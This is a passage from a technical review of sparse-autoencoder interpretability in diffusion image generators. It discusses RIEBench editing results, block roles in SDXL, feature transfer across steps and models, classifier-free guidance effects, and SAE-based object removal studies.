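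The EPFL study argues that the test measures sensitivity, specificity and causality together. A pig feature has to be active when a pig appears, leave other things alone, and change the picture when transferred. This fairly describes what a set of features must do to score well, but the sets are large. With $k=160$, the four SAEs together can use at most 640 features at any one position, and the largest transfers in the published series involve that many. Such an edit can succeed even if a person could name only a few of its features. RIEBench therefore gives more support to the claim that the dictionary's features are useful together for editing than to the claim that each feature has its own meaning.

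### The laptop that comes back

Edits meant to delete an object often move it elsewhere in the picture instead. In the paper's example, the original prompt describes a lion in a suit at a table with a laptop, and the edit should remove the laptop.

The set-up makes this failure likely. The prompt still mentions a laptop, and seven of the 11 transformer blocks process it without any intervention. In the four edited blocks, the subtraction applies only where the laptop was, so nothing prevents the generator from drawing one on the other side of the table. The study suggests choosing the features better or subtracting them across the whole image. Other researchers have since tested object removal in SDXL Turbo.

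The scoring probably adds to the difficulty. The edit prompt describes a lion in a suit at a table and doesn't mention a laptop. A picture with a laptop still fits that description well, so CLIP similarity has little room to rise when the laptop disappears. A detector that checks whether the object is still there would measure removal more directly.

A lead in the other eight categories doesn't guarantee good edits either. The researchers say that poses are hard to change in RIEBench because each intervention essentially adds one vector to a masked area. A dog's jump depends on where its legs go, and an average over the whole dog discards that information. To change style, the researchers apply the features across the entire grid. In their clown example, they conclude that fewer features, and probably a lower strength, would have been better.

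### Which blocks supplied the features

The ranking puts features from all four blocks in one list, so the researchers could count how many of the chosen features came from each block. Up.0.1 supplied the most features for changes of colour, material, background and style. Up.0.0 supplied the most in the other five categories, which involve objects, content and pose. This agrees with the proposed roles of up.0.1 as the style block and up.0.0 as the detail block. Few features came from mid.0, which is consistent with its weak effects in the earlier tests.

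Few features came from down.2.1 either. Surkov and colleagues call this surprising, because single features from this block had changed pictures dramatically. The result is also hard to reconcile with the role they give the block in their slides, since other blocks supplied more features both for changing style and for adding objects.

The paired prompts may explain this, but that is an inference the experiment doesn't test. Both generations start from the same noise and nearly the same words, so they probably share much of their composition. A down.2.1 feature that helps set the framing would then be about equally active in both and score close to zero, like the big-eyes feature in the invented example. The authors think the paired prompts also help up.0.0 by providing the context its details need.

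Shared composition can't be the whole explanation, because many down.2.1 features respond to particular objects. A feature for pigs should differ sharply between a pig and a bunny, however similar the framing. But the count may understate the importance of such a feature. Changing the animal might take one strong feature in down.2.1 and forty small ones in up.0.0, for the edges of the snout, the ears and so on. Up.0.0 would then make up most of the count even if the down.2.1 feature caused most of the change. The formula also uses shares of activity within each dictionary, so a block that spreads a change over many features will rarely have one near the top of the list.

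The ranking measures how active a feature is, which may be quite different from the effect of adding it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) draws this distinction for language models, separating features that mainly capture patterns in the input from features that have an understandable effect on the output. If the same holds for image generators, selecting features by activity will include some that have little effect and miss others that would have a large one. The EPFL study's use of the mid.0 count as evidence of low causal impact has the same weakness, although the single-feature edits also suggest low impact there.

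Later evidence also suggests that down.2.1 matters for objects. *ESSI* (2026) learned features for 20 kinds of object in SDXL Turbo, and in its preliminary experiments, features from this block outperformed those from the other blocks. One could settle the question within RIEBench by transferring features from one block at a time and comparing the four resulting curves.

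## Transfer to more steps and other models, and independent tests

The RIEBench edits already involved some transfer, because Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs only on one-step generations but ran the benchmark with four denoising steps. They averaged each feature's coefficients over the steps before ranking them. The SAE edits still led in eight of nine categories, so the features must remain useful over four steps. SDXL base is a harder case because it is a different model and takes dozens of steps.

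### From one step to dozens

The SAEs fit SDXL base without any changes because its blocks also produce updates of 1,280 numbers per position. SDXL base works on a 32 by 32 grid instead of 16 by 16, but the grid size doesn't matter because the SAEs treat all positions alike.

The researchers measured the explained variance of the $k=160$ SAEs on 100 random images, at every step of four-step SDXL Turbo and of a 20-step run of SDXL base. They report that it stayed high throughout, so the learned directions still cover most of what the blocks add. Individual directions may still have changed meaning, because 160 features can add up to the right vector even if some of them now represent something else. The researchers also didn't train an SAE on SDXL base for comparison, so the study doesn't show how much worse the SAEs fit because they were trained on one step.

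Their second measurement uses cosine similarity to compare the feature coefficients at each step with those from the step before. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of coefficients have the same proportions and 0 when they have no active feature in common. The similarity rose quickly at the start and then stayed high for most of the process.

*D-Scope*, an independent study by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found similar transfer between two other models. They trained SAEs on the one-step generator SANA-Sprint and reused them in SANA, its slower teacher model. For each of the 1,000 small edits in their benchmark, such as making a dress red, they picked one feature and added its direction inside the object's outline at every step. They measured how much closer this brought the region to a description of the desired result, and compared the gain with that from activation steering based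 on a matched target picture. Averaged over 15 dictionaries, the single feature achieved 79% of the steering gain in SANA-Sprint and 82% in SANA.

The SAE edits disturbed the rest of the picture more in SANA than in SANA-Sprint. Reusing the SAEs is probably not the main cause, because activation steering's LPIPS outside the edited region also rose, from 0.147 in SANA-Sprint to 0.219 in SANA. Xu and colleagues chose the best strength for each edit after seeing the scores, which makes the gains in both models look larger. They also didn't train new SAEs on the teacher. Still, the result makes it less likely that the EPFL group's transfer is peculiar to SDXL.

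### Why guidance complicates an edit

SDXL base normally uses classifier-free guidance, which SDXL Turbo leaves off by default. At each denoising step, the network runs once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between the two noise predictions:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\varnothing} + w\,(\varepsilon_c - \varepsilon_{\varnothing}).$$

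Here $\varepsilon_c$ is the prediction with the prompt, $\varepsilon_\varnothing$ is the prediction without it, and $w$ is the guidance scale. Suppose that adding a feature changes either prediction by about the same amount, $\delta$. There are three ways to apply it:

| Intervention | Change in the guided prediction | With $w=5$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add in both passes | $\delta$ | $\delta$ |
| Add in the prompted pass only | $w\delta$ | $5\delta$ |
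| Add in the prompted pass, subtract in the unprompted pass | $(2w-1)\delta$ | $9\delta$ |

Adding a feature in both passes makes it drop out of the difference that guidance amplifies. The EPFL group saw the same pattern with a tiger-texture feature from up.0.1. When they added it in both passes, no texture appeared, even at twice the strength they used for the other two methods. Adding it only in the prompted pass worked, and adding it there while subtracting it in the unprompted pass worked best.

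They attribute the failure to the two additions inhibiting each other. The simple calculation suggests instead that the feature has its ordinary effect but, unlike the prompt, is not amplified. It also suggests that the third method may look best partly because it makes a stronger edit at the same nominal strength.

### When features take effect

The researchers also limited interventions to part of a 25-step generation, using seven features from the $k=10$ SAEs, including "evil", "cartoon", "beard" and "tiger texture", on pictures of a pirate and a cat. Editing at every step changed the pictures heavily, while starting later preserved more of the original. When they edited for only five steps at a time, features from up.0.1 began to have an effect later than features from down.2.1. This fits the proposed roles of the two blocks, but the researchers only judged pictures from two prompts by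 eye.

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi found a similar order in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older model. They trained separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step generation. Early in the generation, they could confine a bee, a book or a dog to a chosen quarter of the picture, but attempts to change the style changed the composition instead. In the middle, they could make the picture look like a cartoon or a painting but could no longer move its objects. At the end, they could change only minor textures.

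Their SAEs could partly predict the layout from the first step, before the model's output showed anything recognisable. The predicted outlines overlapped with the objects in the finished picture with a score of about 0.26 (the shared area divided by the combined area). All three blocks they examined contained this information, and they saw no strong specialisation between them. This result comes from another model, but it is a reason not to assume that a single block handles composition. They also steered successfully in the bottleneck, the counterpart of mid.0, although the early edits had to be strong.

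Tinaz and colleagues object that the EPFL study misses how features develop over time because it trained on a single-step model. The transfer tests partly answer this objection, since the one-step features also work at other steps. But a dictionary learned from one-step data can't include a direction that never appears in that data and matters only midway through a long generation. The high explained variance suggests that such directions account for little of the updates, though a small part of an update can still matter to the picture.

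### A new dictionary for FLUX

FLUX Schnell is a transformer without a U-net, so it has no counterparts to the four SDXL blocks, and its vectors have 3,072 entries instead of 1,280. The EPFL group therefore had to train a new SAE. They chose layer 18 because its activations were larger than those of other layers, and because it seemed influential when they disabled layers, swapped activations and tried simple steering. They generated images in one step for 1 million prompts and kept a random tenth of the layer's update vectors. The resulting SAE has 12,288 features, with $k=20$.

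Features from this SAE also changed pictures in four-step FLUX Schnell and in 25-step generations by FLUX dev, a related model, without further training. The researchers added each feature to the output of layer 18 and every layer after it. This alters the model more than adding the feature to one block would, and it shows less about what layer 18 does by itself.

The evidence for FLUX consists of example pictures, which show that some features can steer the model. The researchers report no explained variance, specificity scores or RIEBench results for the FLUX SAE, so the examples don't show how many features can do this or whether they work better than neurons or activation steering.

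### How much the features change over fifty steps

*SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) trained one dictionary, with 10,240 features and $k=20$, for the same four blocks and all 50 steps of an SDXL base generation. Because the blocks' updates differ in size and distribution, SharedSAE rescales them and applies a small block-specific adjustment before encoding. It also shifts the features' scores by a learned amount that depends on the step and the block.

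SharedSAE left an average of 0.400 of the variance unexplained across the four blocks, compared with 0.492 for separate EPFL-style SAEs. The difference was largest in down.2.1, at 0.403 against 0.557. This doesn't establish that training on all steps is better, because each method had different data to reconstruct. Lei and Yao tested SharedSAE over the whole 50-step process and the EPFL-style SAEs on a single step without guidance. Unexplained variance is relative to the variation in the data, which over 50 steps includes differences between early and late steps. If those differences are easy to reconstruct, SharedSAE's score improves even if its dictionary is no better at capturing what distinguishes one picture from another.

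The 0.492 can't be compared directly with the EPFL paper's figures either. The EPFL group's SAEs with $k=20$ left 21% to 34% of the variance unexplained in the group's test, while the EPFL-style SAEs in Lei and Yao's test left 42% to 56% unexplained. The SAEs did best on down.2.1 in the first test and worst on it in the second. Lei and Yao used other prompts and measured variance after rescaling the updates. They describe these SAEs as the published ones but give them 10,240 features each, twice as many as the EPFL group's best SAEs have. Results for nominally similar SAEs differ more between the two tests than SharedSAE's results differ from its rivals', so the set-up seems to matter at least as much as the choice of dictionary.

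The EPFL-style SAEs did better than SharedSAE on one test of stability. For eight kinds of object, Lei and Yao listed the ten features most specific to the object, then repeated this with new images generated from the same prompts but different random seeds. The overlap between the two lists, measured as shared features divided by all features on either list, was 0.737 for the EPFL-style SAEs and 0.525 for SharedSAE. That is roughly eight or nine shared features out of ten, compared with seven. The test changed only the seeds for the images, so it doesn't show whether a retrained SAE would learn the same dictionary. Lei and Yao suspect that random differences accumulate over 50 steps, which would put SharedSAE at a disadvantage.

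They also tracked how the features that best represent a concept change during generation. In down.2.1, the overlap between the top five features at a given step and the top five at the first step fell from 0.746 to 0.485 as generation proceeded. The overlap also fell in the other three blocks. Down.2.1 remained the largest contributor for most concepts, but its share of the activity generally fell while the shares of mid.0 and up.0.1 rose. This agrees with the EPFL group's interventions, in which up.0.1 features had their effect later.

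A drop of this size is compatible with the high similarity that the EPFL group found between consecutive steps, because small changes can add up. Suppose the vector of coefficients turns by 3 degrees from each step to the next in a 20-step generation, always in the same direction. Any two consecutive vectors then have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but the first and last are 57 degrees apart, with a similarity of only 0.54. The two measures also differ, since cosine similarity covers every active feature while Lei and Yao's overlap covers only five. Part of the drift may come from SharedSAE's own time-dependent shift, which directly affects which features enter the top $k$.

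The EPFL group's second measurement supports the claim that the set of features changes gradually, which is weaker than the claim that it stays constant. To test whether it stays constant, the group would have to compare each step with the first.

A dictionary may not need much information about time to cope with this change. In *TIDE*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on PixArt, a diffusion transformer, with and without a scaling and shift that depend on the step. They expected the timing to matter because early activations contain mostly noise and late ones contain much more of the picture. Without their additional sampling technique, the time-dependent version was modestly better than the plain SAE, lowering the validation error from 0.0123 to 0.0102 and raising the cosine similarity between original and reconstruction from 0.935 to 0.944. The plain SAE was also trained on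 activations from many noise levels, so the result supports sharing one dictionary across steps more than training on a single step.

### Removing objects

Object deletion was the weak point on RIEBench, where the object often reappeared elsewhere. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues tested object removal with the EPFL group's SAE for up.0.1 in SDXL Turbo in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026). Their prompts come from UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that combines 20 kinds of object with 50 artistic styles. They first found the features most specific to an object, then marked every position where one of those features was more active than its average.

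They then tried two ways of removing the object. Steering shifts the vectors at the marked positions along the feature's direction, with a multiplier between −1 and −40. Replacement uses the SAE only to locate the object, then overwrites each marked vector with one from a random unmarked position in the same picture.

| | Images with visible artifacts | Target object no longer recognised | Other objects still recognised |
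| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 1% | – | – |
| Steering | 61% | 13.92% | 85.55% |
| Replacement | 8% | 14.41% | 86.06% |

Qwen2-VL, an image-reading model, checked the images for artifacts such as blank patches and ghostly outlines. Cassano and colleagues had 18 people check its judgement on 150 images, though these came from another SAE and from Stable Diffusion. The people found artifacts in 90.7% of the steered images and Qwen2-VL in 39.5%, while their results were close on images made with replacement. The 61% is therefore unlikely to consist mostly of false positives.

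The removal figures overstate the effect of both methods, neither of which removed objects to any measurable extent. The researchers used a classifier to check whether the object was still there, and it failed to recognise about 14% of the objects they were trying to keep and about the same share of the targets. SDXL Turbo was not fine-tuned on the benchmark, which may contribute to the classifier's baseline error rate.

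Replacement can work well in other models. With three other SAEs, in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on UnlearnCanvas, it made the target unrecognisable in 85% to 94% of cases. Something specific to the SDXL Turbo test must have gone wrong, and the choice of block is an obvious candidate. The test used up.0.1, the style block. If disabling the whole block mainly removes colour and texture, deleting a few of its features is unlikely to remove an object. The three other blocks in the study have also made their contributions before the data reaches up.0.1.

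Both methods may also have failed because the features missed much of the object, since both use the same marked positions. RIEBench edited all four blocks and still had trouble with deletion, so adding down.2.1 might not fix the problem. The printed formula for steering also subtracts a negative multiple of the feature, which would strengthen it. This is probably a notation error, and it can't explain why replacement failed as well.

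SharedSAE provides some evidence that wider interventions can remove concepts. Lei and Yao suppress ten features per block in all four blocks and at every step of SDXL base. On 142 prompts, the number of images in which a detector found exposed body parts fell from 59 to 1. They also tried to remove 16 other concepts and mostly succeeded, but they show this only through example pictures. Sometimes another object appeared in the removed object's shape, such as a person in place of a horse. Their test used a different model, dictionary and number of steps from Cassano and colleagues' test, as well as different blocks. Repeating the UnlearnCanvas test with the EPFL group's SAE for down.2.1 would isolate the effect of the block.

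The artifacts are evidence against strong steering with these features, whatever the reason removal failed. At the median strength, every steered vector in SDXL Turbo had a length outside the range found in images generated without intervention, so the later layers received inputs unlike their normal ones. Replacement, which uses vectors the network produced for the same picture, caused far fewer artifacts.

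The sharp contrast Cassano and colleagues draw between detecting a concept and controlling it may not extend to gentler edits. Xu and colleagues also warn that interpreting a feature doesn't establish that it can control generation, but their single-feature edits moved the target region towards the description, on average, with every dictionary they tried. They selected each feature by the image patches that activate it most, so those patches do help predict its effect, though they predict its side effects less well. When Xu and colleagues improved the selection by contrasting "red dress" with plain "dress", the target score rose in all 45 comparisons between matched set-ups, but the rest of the picture didn't consistently change less. In one example with a red-dress feature, doubling the strength didn't raise the target score further and nearly doubled the change outside the dress.
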